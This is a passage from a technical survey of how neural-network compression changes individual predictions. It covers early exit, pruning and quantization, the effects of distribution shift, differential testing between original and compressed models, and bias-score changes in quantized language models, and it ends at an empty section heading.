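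| Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Last layer | Image leaves at | Type of mistake | Compared with the full network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Exit 1 | Underthinking | New error |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Exit 2 | Overthinking | New error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Exit 2 | Underthinking | Both wrong |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Exit 1 | None | Correction |

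Exiting at the first classifier that gives the correct answer would have helped much more on corrupted images than on clean ones. It would have raised the accuracy of ResNet-56, an image network, on a ten-class test from 91.2% to 96.3% on clean images and from 66.7% to 80.1% on corrupted ones. Practical exit rules, which don't have the correct label, gained only about 1 point over the last layer on corrupted images. On average, the gap between practical and ideal exits was 5 points wider on corrupted images than on clean ones.

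Underthinking increased: confidence became a poorer guide to accuracy at every exit, so more images exited too soon. Overthinking also increased, with later classifiers overturning correct answers more often. A stricter threshold reduced underthinking but increased overthinking, so it didn't close the gap.

Training on artificially altered images improved confidence calibration and reduced both kinds of mistake. Recomputing the network's stored averages on the corrupted data raised accuracy by about 10 points but barely changed either kind of mistake. So a network can recover much of its accuracy while its exit decisions stay about as poor as before.

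### Missing states in language models

A language model can apply the exit rule to every token it generates. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) compared three confidence measures in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*. The margin between the top two tokens' probabilities generally saved the most layers.

Early exit causes a problem in text generation that it doesn't cause in image classification. Each layer of a language model uses its stored states for all the earlier tokens. Suppose the fifth token exits after layer 10 of 40 and the sixth token needs all 40 layers. Layers 11 to 40 then need states for the fifth token that the model never computed. The usual shortcut, called state copying, fills in the missing states using the fifth token's layer-10 activations. This can change the sixth token's scores even though that token runs through every layer. It also makes the sixth token's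 states slightly wrong, and the seventh token uses the states of both. If the model picks a different token as a result, that token affects all the later text.

Schuster and colleagues isolated the effect of copying by letting each token exit at the first layer whose top prediction matched the last layer's. They used an eight-layer T5 model to summarize news articles and scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary on a scale of 0 to 100. The score fell only slightly, from 38.32 to 38.24, while the average token used 1.53 layers.

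Bae (2025), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms*, reports larger losses from the same kind of experiment with larger models and longer summaries:

| Model | Material summarized | ROUGE-L with all layers | ROUGE-L with matching exits and copied states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5-small | News articles | 37.82 | 37.60 |
| T5-large | News articles | 41.15 | 40.15 |
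| LongT5-base | Patents | 49.68 | 44.99 |
| LongT5-base | Groups of news articles | 37.62 | 29.63 |

Bae attributes the losses to model size and output length. The two news results support model size as a cause because they use the same material. The evidence for length is weaker because the long summaries came from a different model, although errors that build up from token to token would cause larger losses in longer outputs.

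Bae avoids copying states by holding back tokens that exited early and running their skipped layers together with the next token that needs the full depth, so later tokens have real states to use. Exiting very early can also fail. When every token exited after the first or second layer of T5-large, the model scored almost zero and wrote abnormally long text. Generating that text could take longer than running all the layers.

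Liu and colleagues measured how much early exit reduces accuracy on reasoning tasks. In a version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained for early exit, half the tokens exited after layer 15 of 40. Accuracy fell from 26.4% to 21.6% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 43.0% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. With other models and settings, accuracy on GSM8K fell by as much as 33 points. The Llama 2 model still summarized news articles about as well as before.

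The software that serves the model can do even more damage. Some systems process requests in batches and make every token in a batch exit early when most of them qualify. In the same experiment, this forced 17% of tokens on GSM8K and 28% on BBH to exit when the exit rule would have kept them going, and accuracy fell to 3.2% and 13.2%, respectively. Testing the model one request at a time would have missed this.

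Liu and colleagues also set thresholds so that 1% or 3% of the tokens produced by early exit would differ from the full model's choice, given the same preceding text. They chose these thresholds using held-out text, so the rates in use may differ. As with quantization, even a low rate per token makes at least one change likely in a long answer. At the 1% target, scores for news summaries changed by −1.4 to +1.0 points, depending on the model.

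Newer models may also have less to gain from early exit, as Liu and colleagues cite evidence that its potential has shrunk from one generation to the next. That potential remains highest in models with more than 20 billion parameters and in dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

### Guarantees on disagreement

Schuster and colleagues and Jazbec and colleagues choose the threshold so that disagreement with the full network stays within a stated limit. Let *D* be the difference between the early-exit answer and the full network's answer to the same input. For a classifier, *D* is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match, so its average is the share of decisions that change. For generated text, *D* can be a distance between the two texts, such as one minus their ROUGE-L overlap on a scale of 0 to 1. The guarantee is

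P(E[*D*] ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here E[*D*] is the average difference over all inputs of the kind the engineer sampled, ε is the tolerance and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The probability is over the random choice of held-out inputs used to set the threshold. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, at least 90% of such samples would give a threshold that changes no more than 5% of decisions. The held-out inputs don't need correct labels, because the full network's answers serve as the reference.

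Schuster and colleagues start with the strictest threshold and work down. At each step, they use a statistical test to check whether the average difference is within the tolerance. They stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed, or run the full model if none did.

Jazbec and colleagues also offer a weaker guarantee, under which disagreement stays within ε on average over possible held-out samples. For a classifier with *n* held-out inputs, *d* of which get a different answer, the threshold has to satisfy

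(*d* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε

With 100 inputs and a tolerance of 5%, the network may disagree with its full version on at most four of them. The method assumes that average disagreement doesn't rise as the threshold gets stricter.

Early exit saves less computation when the tolerance is stricter. Jazbec and colleagues applied the stronger guarantee to a network that labels every pixel in street scenes. On average, the network exited 62% earlier with a tolerance of 10%, 39% earlier at 5% and only 6% earlier at 1%.

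What the guarantee counts also matters. The two papers offer versions that use correct labels, and these give different results for the example of 1,000 photographs:

| What the method counts | Count in the example | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New errors minus corrections (Jazbec and colleagues) | 12 − 12 | 0% |
| New errors only (Schuster and colleagues) | 12 | 1.2% |
| All changed decisions | 33 | 3.3% |

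Jazbec and colleagues tested early exit on ImageNet with four networks, limiting new errors minus corrections to 5%. The networks skipped an average of about 61% of their layers under the weaker guarantee and 46% under the stronger one. This limit does not cap the number of changed answers, because corrections cancel new errors. An engineer who needs the same answers as the full network has to limit all changes.

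Even that limit applies only to the average. If a class makes up a share *s* of the inputs, up to ε/*s* of its answers can change without breaking the guarantee. With a tolerance of 5%, half the answers could change in a class that makes up 10% of the inputs, and all of them could change in a class that makes up 5%. In the example, all 33 changed decisions could belong to one class of 40 photographs.

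One solution is to find a threshold for each class and use the strictest for every input. This requires enough held-out examples of each class. By the formula above, a class with fewer than 19 examples can't meet a 5% tolerance even if none of its answers change.

The guarantees also require the inputs in use to come from the same distribution as the held-out sample. Suppose early exit changes 1% of answers for easy images and 21% for hard ones. If 90% of the held-out images are easy, the average is 3%. If only half the images in use are easy, the average rises to 11%, even though the rate for each type is the same. Blur or noise could also raise the rate within each type.

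### Auditing by exit depth

For an image classifier, an auditor can run every test image through all the layers once and record the answer and confidence at each exit, along with the correct label. The auditor can then use these records to work out the result of any threshold without running the network again. A language model that copies states has to generate its text again for each threshold, because an early exit changes the computation for later tokens. The auditor should use the same serving software and batch sizes as the deployed system.

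The audit should then report, for each exit and each class, how many inputs left there, how often their answers matched the full network's, and how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Overall agreement can hide a weak exit. In the example, early exit matched the full network on 96.7% of all photographs but only 94.5% of those that left early. With a stricter threshold, fewer photographs would leave early, so overall agreement could rise even if the early answers were no more reliable.

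In deployment, an input that exits early has no full-network answer to compare with. The operator can keep measuring agreement by running a random sample of these inputs through the remaining layers. Monitoring exit depth takes less computation, but a rise in early exits doesn't always mean that the inputs have become easier. When Liu and colleagues' models fell into repetitive loops while continuing passages from books, the share of tokens exiting early rose towards 98%.

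There is little direct evidence on how early exit affects different groups of people. The experiments above mostly used photographs of objects and animals, street scenes, news articles and reasoning problems, and reported averages. Kaya and colleagues' finding that early classifiers fail on atypical images suggests that a group with few training examples could be at risk, but the effect depends on how confident those classifiers are. If their confidence is low, the group's inputs run through more layers, which takes longer but is more likely to preserve the full network's answers. If they give wrong answers with high confidence, the group loses correct answers that the later layers would have given. An auditor therefore needs both the exit depth and the agreement rate for each group.

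## Inputs the test set does not contain

Engineers decide how far to compress a model by checking its accuracy on a test set, and they often use similar data to finetune it or choose its rounding scales. The compressed model therefore matches the original on similar inputs, but it may not match on foggy photographs, text in another language or a document a hundred times as long. These are examples of "distribution shift", a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data used to train or test it.

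Compression can change more decisions on shifted inputs than on ordinary ones for two reasons. More of the original model's answers usually have small margins on shifted inputs. Compression may also disturb the scores more, because weights that matter little for ordinary inputs can matter for unusual ones. By Felicio's formula, the two effects multiply. If 2% of decisions change on ordinary images, and both the density of near-ties and the average disturbance are 50% higher on foggy images, about 4.5% of decisions change on the foggy images.

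### How much pruning a network tolerates

In *Lost in Pruning* (2021), Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues measured how far they could prune image classifiers before accuracy fell on ordinary and on corrupted images. They removed some of a trained network's weights, retrained it and repeated this, testing the network at each level of sparsity. The corrupted images had noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage, at severity level three of five.

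They define a network's prune potential on a set of images as the highest sparsity at which its error on those images is at most 0.5 points above the original's. They also define excess error as a network's error on shifted images minus its error on ordinary ones. Suppose the original's error is 8% on ordinary images and 20% on noisy ones, while the pruned network's is 8.4% and 23%. The pruned network is within the 0.5-point limit on ordinary images but not on noisy ones. Its excess error is 14.6 points compared with the original's 12, so pruning has added 2.6 points of error that doesn't show up on ordinary images.

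The first two networks below classify ImageNet photographs, and the rest classify CIFAR-10 images. The figures for corrupted images are averages over the types of corruption. The last column compares the number of weights the network must keep in the two cases.

| Network | What they pruned | Prune potential, ordinary images | Prune potential, corrupted images | Weights needed on corrupted images, relative to ordinary ones |
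| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | Single weights | 85.8% | 63.6% | 2.6 times |
| ResNet18 | Whole filters | 13.7% | 13.5% | 1.0 times |
| ResNet20 | Single weights | 84.9% | 66.7% | 2.2 times |
| VGG16 | Single weights | 98.0% | 80.9% | 9.6 times |
| WRN16-8 | Single weights | 98.0% | 95.7% | 2.2 times |

The prune potential of WRN16-8 hardly changed, although the network needed about twice as many weights on corrupted images as on ordinary ones. VGG16 tolerated just as much pruning on ordinary images but needed almost ten times as many weights on corrupted ones, so testing on ordinary images could not show the difference between the two networks. The prune potential of the ResNet18 with pruned filters also hardly changed, but it was low to begin with.

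Results vary widely between corruptions, which the averages don't show. For ResNet20, JPEG compression made little difference to how accuracy changed with pruning, while the prune potential fell to almost zero for three kinds of noise. A potential of zero means that every pruned version was more than 0.5 points worse than the original, so a small loss of accuracy can cause a large fall in prune potential. Removing single weights added at most about 2 points of excess error to ResNet20, and removing filters added at most about 3.

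When Liebenwein and colleagues included nine types of corruption in training and retraining, ResNet20's prune potential returned to about 85%, though it remained much lower for some of the types they had left out. The omitted types came from the same four families as the nine, so the experiment doesn't show how the network would perform on corruption outside those families. They advise against any pruning if unexpected shifts may occur. That would rule out pruning for most systems in open use, and the WRN16-8 result suggests that it is too strict for some networks.

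The pruned networks still behaved more like the originals than a separately trained, unpruned network did. For 2,000 images, Liebenwein and colleagues found the 10% of pixels that mattered most to the original network's answer and hid the rest. The pruned networks made confident predictions from those pixels, but the separately trained network did not. In a second test, they added random noise to 1,000 images. The pruned networks chose the same labels as the original clearly more often than the separately trained network did, although agreement fell as sparsity rose. Despite this resemblance, a pruned network may still be less accurate than the original on corrupted images.

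### Noise and the heavily pruned ImageNet networks

Hooker and colleagues tested the ImageNet networks from their class-by-class study on corrupted copies of the test images. The networks with 90% sparsity had already lost about 4 points of accuracy on ordinary images, so only losses beyond that show extra sensitivity to corruption. The last column, calculated from the paper's results, subtracts the ordinary loss:

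| Test images | Original accuracy | Accuracy at 70% sparsity | Accuracy at 90% sparsity | Extra loss at 90% (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 76.7% | 75.0% | 72.6% | – |
| Changed contrast | 42.3% | 41.3% | 38.0% | 0.2 |
| Changed brightness | 69.5% | 67.5% | 64.1% | 1.3 |
| Fog | 56.2% | 54.5% | 50.4% | 1.8 |
| Pixelation | 57.3% | 54.9% | 51.3% | 2.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 45.4% | 42.0% | 32.9% | 8.5 |
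| Shot noise | 43.8% | 39.9% | 30.8% | 8.9 |
| Impulse noise | 42.2% | 37.9% | 25.3% | 12.9 |

The extra loss was largest for the three kinds of noise. For the other nine corruptions in the paper's detailed results, including five not shown here, it was at most 2 points. At 70% sparsity, even impulse noise added only 2.7 points to the ordinary loss. The results are therefore strong evidence that heavy pruning made these networks sensitive to noise, but much weaker evidence that it made them fragile in general.

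Hooker and colleagues report each loss as a share of the original model's accuracy on the same corruption. By this measure, accuracy fell by 40% for impulse noise. (They attribute this figure to shot noise in their text, but list 30% for shot noise in their detailed results.) Relative figures can exaggerate a loss when accuracy is very low. On ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that its creators chose because classifiers get them wrong, accuracy fell by 60% in relative terms, but in absolute terms it fell from 0.89% to 0.36%, or from about 67 correct answers to 27.

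### Quantized models on shifted data

In *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022) quantized eight networks to 8 or 16 bits with TensorFlow Lite and Core ML, Google's and Apple's tools for running models on phones. They then counted how many decisions changed, rather than comparing only accuracy, on 42 shifted sets of images or text. In 241 of 294 comparisons, more decisions changed on the shifted data than on the ordinary test set.

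The clearest example is LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits. TensorFlow Lite's 8-bit version gave a different answer from the original on 14 of 10,000 ordinary digits and on 542 digits with artificial fog added. Accuracy on the foggy digits rose by 0.78 points, so an evaluator who checked only accuracy would have seen a slight improvement.

The overall count compares numbers of changed decisions, not rates, which makes it less informative when the test sets differ in size. For photographs from wildlife cameras, the shifted set is larger than the ordinary one. One quantized network changed 14,279 answers on the shifted set, while the ordinary set has 8,154 images. A higher count on the shifted set therefore doesn't prove that the rate increased. The digit and CIFAR-10 sets don't have this problem.

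In the CIFAR-10 results, TensorFlow Lite's 8-bit versions of the two networks changed fewer answers on the shifted set in 33 of 38 comparisons. The 8-bit version of one network changed between 51 and 164 answers on each of the first 15 corruptions in alphabetical order, and between 604 and 883 on each of the last four. The same network's other quantized versions show no such jump. An inconsistency between test runs would explain this better than any property of the images.

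Small margins explain most of the decision changes. In one example, the original model gave its chosen class a probability of at least 0.8 on 92% of the images whose labels stayed the same, but on only 21% of those whose labels changed. Hu and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict decision changes from the original model's margin, measured in probability. In 23 of 30 cases, the classifiers ranked a changed input as riskier than an unchanged one more than 90% of the time. An operator could therefore use margins to find risky inputs without knowing the correct answers. But the method would miss some changes. On CIFAR-10, 226 answers changed despite margins above 0.95, all in TensorFlow Lite's 8-bit versions.

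Simulating the rounding during training generally kept accuracy closer to the original model's and reduced the number of decision changes. Retraining the original model on the inputs whose decisions had changed helped less, because quantizing the retrained model replaced the old decision changes with new ones.

### Pruned networks that became more robust

Pruning can also improve accuracy on corrupted images. *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021) tested six pruning methods on five networks at sparsities from 50% to 95%, using CIFAR-10 and its corrupted versions. They trained each combination five times and compared the results with unpruned networks.

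The two traditional methods, pruning once before finetuning and pruning gradually during training, made accuracy on corrupted images worse, especially at high sparsity. Hooker and colleagues had used gradual pruning. The other four methods improved accuracy on corrupted images and roughly maintained it on ordinary ones:

- Weight rewinding trains the network fully, prunes it, resets the remaining weights to their values from early in training and trains again.
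- Learning-rate rewinding keeps the trained weights but repeats the original schedule of large and then small training steps.
- Edge-popup never trains the weights. It starts with a network of random weights and uses the training data to decide which ones to remove.
- Biprop works like edge-popup but also reduces each remaining weight to a single bit.

The rewinding methods gave moderate gains, while edge-popup and biprop gave larger ones but sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary images. Diffenderfer and colleagues conclude that the earlier losses came from unsuitable pruning methods or from networks without enough spare capacity.

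The choice of method can't fully explain the conflict, because Liebenwein and colleagues also repeated the original training schedule after each round of pruning, which is essentially learning-rate rewinding, and still found losses. Spare capacity might explain why WRN16-8 coped well, but VGG16 seemed to have just as much and did not. Part of the conflict may come from the measures, since Diffenderfer and colleagues average accuracy over all the corruptions, while prune potential sets a limit for each one. A network that gains 3 points of accuracy on blur and loses 2 on noise can improve on average and still have a prune potential of zero for noise.

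A compressed model can also become more accurate on corrupted images while changing its answers. A network made with edge-popup shares no trained weights with the original, so it probably differs from the original much as a separately trained network would. Even ordinary quantization can have this effect. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Core ML's 8-bit version of ResNet-20 was 1.98 points more accurate than the original on images with zoom blur, but 392 of its 10,000 answers were different.

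### Other languages, long documents and long reasoning

Most tests of quantized language models use short questions in English. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, changed both the length and the language by asking models to find a piece of information hidden in a long text in one of 26 languages. They compared five models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each with five quantization schemes. Most of the results below are for texts of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

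The two 8-bit schemes changed average accuracy by −1.3 to +1.9 points, whether the text was in English, another widely used language or a language with little material online. The three 4-bit schemes lowered it by 2.1 to 4.6 points in English, by up to 14 points in other widely used languages and by up to 8.4 points in languages with little material online. Losses also grew with text length, reaching an average of 23 points at 128,000 tokens under the worst scheme.

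One model accounts for much of the largest loss. Under NF4, a 4-bit format that several popular software libraries use by default, the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost 59 points across the languages. Because the averages cover five models, this loss alone lowers them by almost 12 points. The similarly sized Qwen model gained 0.6 points under NF4. The results show that one widely used combination of model and format can fail badly on long foreign texts, and that tests of a similar model might not reveal the failure, but they don't show that 4-bit models generally fail on such texts.

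Mekala and colleagues also asked the models to write short biographies. The same Llama model gave no checkable facts in 29% of its answers before quantization and in 52% under NF4. A multiple-choice test would miss this change, because the model has to choose an option.

Researchers disagree about whether quantization does more harm in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024), which covers more than 20 languages and models with 8 to 103 billion parameters, found larger losses in those languages on automatic tests. Human judges also noticed damage that the automatic scores missed. Mekala and colleagues found no consistent pattern. One 4-bit scheme hurt performance slightly more in languages with other scripts, while another hurt it more in languages with the Latin alphabet. Differences in the tasks may explain some of the disagreement,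 since finding a hidden item in a text demands less of a model than writing well in the same language.

*Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* (2026) offers one explanation for uneven losses between scripts. A language model's last layer has a row of weights for every token, and the rows for tokens that were rare in training have small, similar weights. Quantization can leave such a token unable to score higher than every other token, so the model can no longer produce it. Across all the settings tested, a Qwen model lost 27% of its Korean tokens and 23% of its Thai ones, but only 0.3% of its Latin ones. These losses may matter less in practice than they appear to, because the lost tokens are rare and a model can often spell the same word with smaller pieces.

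The calibration data may also matter. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) studied models with 3-bit weights and English calibration data, and found that perplexity rose most in languages that are distant from English and use other scripts. Small corrections trained for each language recovered 70% to 83% of the loss in Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and Korean, compared with 36% to 54% in French and Spanish. These are perplexity results at 3 bits, so they don't show how many answers would change at 4 bits.

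To keep models from abandoning right answers during long reasoning, Lotfi and colleagues lowered the scores of words such as "wait". They tested this on five models with three quantization methods and five sets of problems. It shortened reasoning by 12% to 23% in the quantized models and by 5.6% to 10% in the originals, so quantization seems to worsen an existing tendency. They chose the words for English, so the remedy may not work in other languages.

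### Searching for inputs that separate the models

An evaluator doesn't have to guess which shifts matter. A program can search for inputs on which the original and compressed models give different answers, an approach called differential testing. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, built a search program called DFLARE, which needs only the probabilities that the two models produce. It starts with an image that both models label the same way and repeats these steps:

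1. Alter the best image so far by blurring it, adding noise or changing random pixels.
2. Give the altered image to both models, and stop if their labels differ.
3. Otherwise, score the image by how far apart the models' top probabilities are, with a small bonus if the pair of outputs is unlike any seen before.
4. Keep the altered image if it scores at least as high as the previous best, and discard it if not.
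5. Choose the next type of alteration, favoring those that have raised the score most often.

Suppose both models label a photograph "cat", the original with a probability of 0.90 and the compressed model with 0.88. Blurring the photograph lowers the probabilities to 0.80 and 0.71. The gap has grown from 0.02 to 0.09, so the program keeps the blurred image and alters it again. If adding noise then lowers the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.48, the gap has shrunk to 0.07, so the program discards the noisy version and tries another alteration.

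The bonus for new outputs is worth no more than a gap of 0.001, but without it the average success rate fell from 100% to 83% and searches took about 50 times as long. The bonus probably helps the search keep moving when no single alteration widens the gap. Choosing alterations at random, rather than by their past success, made searches only 9% slower.

Tian and colleagues tested DFLARE on 21 pairs of models. One model in each pair was compressed by pruning, quantization or distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. For each pair, the program started from 500 images, with a limit of three minutes per image, and found a disagreement from all of them. It took an average of 0.52 seconds and 25 trials, running both models once per trial. DiffChaser, an earlier program, took 52 seconds and about 3,640 trials, and succeeded on only 12% to 21% of the ImageNet photographs.

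Shorter time limits lowered the success rate for some quantized models. For one, it fell to 77% with 15 seconds per image and 11% with 5 seconds. These figures conflict with the paper's main results, in which the average search for the same pair took 0.47 seconds. With that average, at least 90% of the searches must have finished within 5 seconds. The shorter tests used more starting images, but the running conditions probably differed too.

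A search can reach a 100% success rate even when the two models differ only slightly. If their decision boundaries are close together but don't coincide, the models disagree on every image in the narrow strip between the boundaries. A series of small alterations can move an image into that strip, so a long enough search should succeed with almost any two models that aren't identical. Ordinary adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a single model, usually land beyond the strip and fool both models. Tian and colleagues found that only about 19 in 10,000 of those made for the original model caused it and its compressed version to give different answers.

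*DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) generates new images instead of altering existing ones. It first trains an image generator, which turns a list of 100 numbers into a picture. It then searches for lists whose pictures are unlike those already found and make the two models' outputs diverge. The search combines promising lists, makes random changes to them and keeps the best results. Filters then remove pictures that look unrealistic.

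DiffGAN found about four times as many disagreements as an earlier program, DRfuzz, in the same time. Aghababaeyan and colleagues left DFLARE out of the comparison because it stops after one disagreement per starting image, and repeated runs produced very similar pictures. They tested pairs of separately built models with similar accuracy rather than compressed models and their originals. Compressed models resemble their originals more closely, so DiffGAN might find fewer disagreements between them.

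DiffGAN's main advantage is that people checked its pictures. Three evaluators judged 80% to 91% of the sampled handwritten digits and 71% to 78% of the sampled CIFAR-10 pictures to be recognizable. The rejected digits included blends of two numbers, which have no right answer. DFLARE has no such check. Its alterations imitate real problems such as dirt on a lens, but they can accumulate with no limit on the total change. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting images may not resemble those a model receives in use.

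### How often users would meet a disagreement

A search shows that disagreements exist and gives examples to study, but it doesn't show how common they are. For an 8-bit version of ResNet-20, DFLARE found a disagreement from every starting image, while only 62 of the 10,000 unaltered test images (0.62%) produced one. A recognizable picture may also be unlikely to occur in practice. DiffGAN's evaluators judged whether they could tell what a picture showed, but not how often a camera would take one like it.

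Tian and colleagues suggest using the time it takes to find an input on which two models disagree as a rough measure of how much the models differ. They slightly changed between 10% and 50% of a network's weights and found that search time fell as the share of changed weights rose, with correlations of −0.97 to −0.99. They also made 13 versions of VGG-16, pruning a different layer in each. Accuracy ranged only from 86.24% to 86.37%, but disagreements were much harder to find when one of the last two layers had been pruned. Search time could therefore help an engineer choose between versions that score the same. But each correlation was calculated from five levels of change, and they compared search time with the share of changed weights, not with the rate of disagreement on real images.

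A repair can also look better than it is if we ignore how common disagreements are. Tian and colleagues trained a small add-on to correct the compressed model's labels, using equal numbers of images with and without disagreements. For the 8-bit ResNet-20, the add-on fixed 15% of the disagreements and created new ones on 0.52% of the other images. At those rates, on 10,000 ordinary test images with 62 disagreements, it would fix about 9 and create about 52, raising the total to about 105.

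To estimate how often the two models would disagree for users, an evaluator has to run both on a random sample of inputs from real use. If the models agree on all of 1,000 such inputs, the evaluator can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.3% of inputs of that kind. A search is more useful for learning what the disagreements look like. If most of them involve noise, for example, the evaluator can collect real photographs taken in poor light and measure the disagreement rate on those.

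## Bias and safety scores in compressed language models

Evaluators also reduce bias and safety to single numbers. A bias score may be the share of answers that rely on a stereotype, and a refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Like accuracy, these numbers can stay the same while many individual responses change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Bias can also rise for one group and fall for another, for example if the model stereotypes men more and women less.

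Suppose an evaluator asks a model 500 questions about men and 500 about women, before and after compression:

| Questions about | Stereotyped answers before | Newly stereotyped | No longer stereotyped | Stereotyped answers after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 100 | 45 | 15 | 130 |
| Women | 100 | 15 | 45 | 70 |
| **Total** | 200 | 60 | 60 | 200 |

The overall score is 20% before and after compression, although 12% of the answers flipped. The score for men rose from 20% to 26%, and the score for women fell from 20% to 14%. If 30 answers had flipped each way in both groups, the overall score and the flip rate would be the same, but neither group's score would have changed.

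Some bias scores have a further cancellation built in. BBQ, a widely used test, includes ambiguous questions that mention two people, such as an old man and a young one, and ask which of them is forgetful without giving enough information to tell. The right answer is "can't be determined". If a model gives *S* stereotyped answers and *A* answers that go against the stereotype on *N* questions, the usual score multiplies the share of questions on which it picks a person by the imbalance between its picks:

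(*S* + *A*)/*N* × (*S* − *A*)/(*S* + *A*) = (*S* − *A*)/*N*

If a model gives 12 stereotyped and 8 anti-stereotyped answers to 100 questions, its bias score is 0.04, the difference between the two counts divided by the number of questions. If compression raises the counts to 32 and 28, the score is still 0.04, although the model now judges people without evidence three times as often.

### Fifty quantized models

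*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with five quantized versions of each, one with 8-bit weights and four with 4-bit weights. The study collected 5.1 million responses to about 86,000 questions from 13 English datasets.

Nine of the datasets offer fixed options. For these, the model's answer was the option whose tokens had the highest average probability. Most of these nine datasets label each option as biased or unbiased. The other four datasets require the model to write a response. Llama Guard, a safety classification model, labeled each of these responses safe or unsafe, and unsafe responses counted as biased.

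About 11% of the overall bias scores changed significantly after quantization, and they rose about as often as they fell. Where there was no significant change, many responses still differed. The quantized models chose a different option on 13% to 14% of the questions in BBQ and in a word-association test. In a set of five-turn conversations, 21% of the final replies flipped between biased and unbiased. (A score without a significant change may still have moved a little.)

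The 21% depends on Llama Guard's labels, which a graduate student checked on 200 pairs of replies from three other datasets. When Llama Guard flagged a change, the student agreed 64% of the time overall, but only 40% to 55% of the time on two of the datasets. Hua and colleagues conclude that the true flip rates on those two may be half the reported ones. However, the student also found a change in 12% of the pairs that Llama Guard had labelled unchanged, and such pairs are usually the majority. At these rates, if Llama Guard flags 20 of 100 pairs, about 13 of those changes are real and it misses about 10 among the other 80, so the true total is about 23. The 12% is probably too high, because the sample contained only questions on which at least one reply had changed. The results for fixed options are stronger evidence because they don't depend on a classifier.

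As with right and wrong answers, these answers were more likely to change when the original model was unsure. Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty on a scale from 0, when one option has all the probability, to 1, when all options are equally likely. Answers above 0.66 were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as answers below 0.33. The rates were 21% and 6% on BBQ, and 11% and 1% on StereoSet, a test of stereotyped sentences. In a dataset about social stigma, where the models were almost certain of every answer, fewer than 1% changed.

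Precision affected the scores more than model size did. About 2% of overall scores changed significantly in the 8-bit versions, compared with 9% to 13% under the 4-bit schemes. Larger models were not consistently more stable than smaller ones.

Hua and colleagues also report that the rate of biased answers rose by 18.6 points for one group and fell by 14.1 for another. These figures come from different models, although the paper describes them as a range within a single model. The rise was for men in a 4-bit version of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the rate for women also rose, by 17.0 points. The fall was for short people in a version of Qwen2.5-14B and was measured on only 64 questions. The average over all five versions of Qwen2.5-14B is a better example of rates moving in opposite directions, since biased answers fell by 10.3 points for short people and rose by 7 for men.

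### Whether uncertainty causes the changes

Uncertain answers might change more often because they are uncertain, or because the questions that produce them are unusual in some other way. To separate these explanations, Hua and colleagues retrained copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B on half of a set of 5,322 BBQ questions. They trained one copy to give "can't be determined" a higher probability than the stereotyped answer, which made it more certain, and another to give the two answers similar probabilities, which made it less certain. When they rounded the weights to 4 bits, the less certain copy changed more of its answers.

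*Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the paper, claims in its abstract that the experiment established "causal evidence". The later version is rightly more cautious, because retraining changes the weights and so may also change how much rounding disturbs the scores. The evidence would be stronger if it showed that rounding moved the scores of both copies by the same amount. The experiment also covers only the smallest model, one quantization scheme and six social groups, which the researchers chose because the answers for those groups had changed most or least often.

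The narrower conclusion is still plausible, because uncertain answers have small margins and so change easily. But small margins don't explain why the changes sometimes favor one group over another. That happens only if the disturbance pushes the group's answers mostly in one direction, and the experiment did not test what determines the direction.

### Opposite shifts for men and women

In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) found a case much like the example of 1,000 questions. They applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. One of their tests was WinoBias, a set of questions about whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about people with different occupations. The bias score is the share of sentences for which the model rates the stereotyped reading above the alternative.

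Compressing Llama-3.1-8B to 3 bits with OmniQuant raised the score for men by about 6 points and lowered it for women by about 4, while the overall score hardly changed. Removing 15% of the layers instead raised the score for men by about 7 points and lowered it for women by about 9.

These shifts may be partly noise. For another compressed version of the same model, the 95% confidence interval for the overall change ran from −9.1 to +4.2 points. An interval for men or women alone would normally be wider, because it is based on fewer sentences. If the 3-bit version's results are about as noisy, shifts of 6 and 4 points are too small to distinguish from no change.

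The score changes for smaller groups are larger, and the estimates are even less precise. In one pruned model, the score for secretaries fell by 53.1 points while the overall score fell by 2.2. The interval for secretaries ran from −77.7 to −14.1, so it is fairly clear that the score fell, but not by how much. In another, the score for people with Down's syndrome rose by 37.5 points, with an interval from −17.3 to +74.4, which includes no change. Wu and colleagues picked these cases because they were the largest shifts among many groups, so they are probably overestimates.

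### Probabilities and written answers

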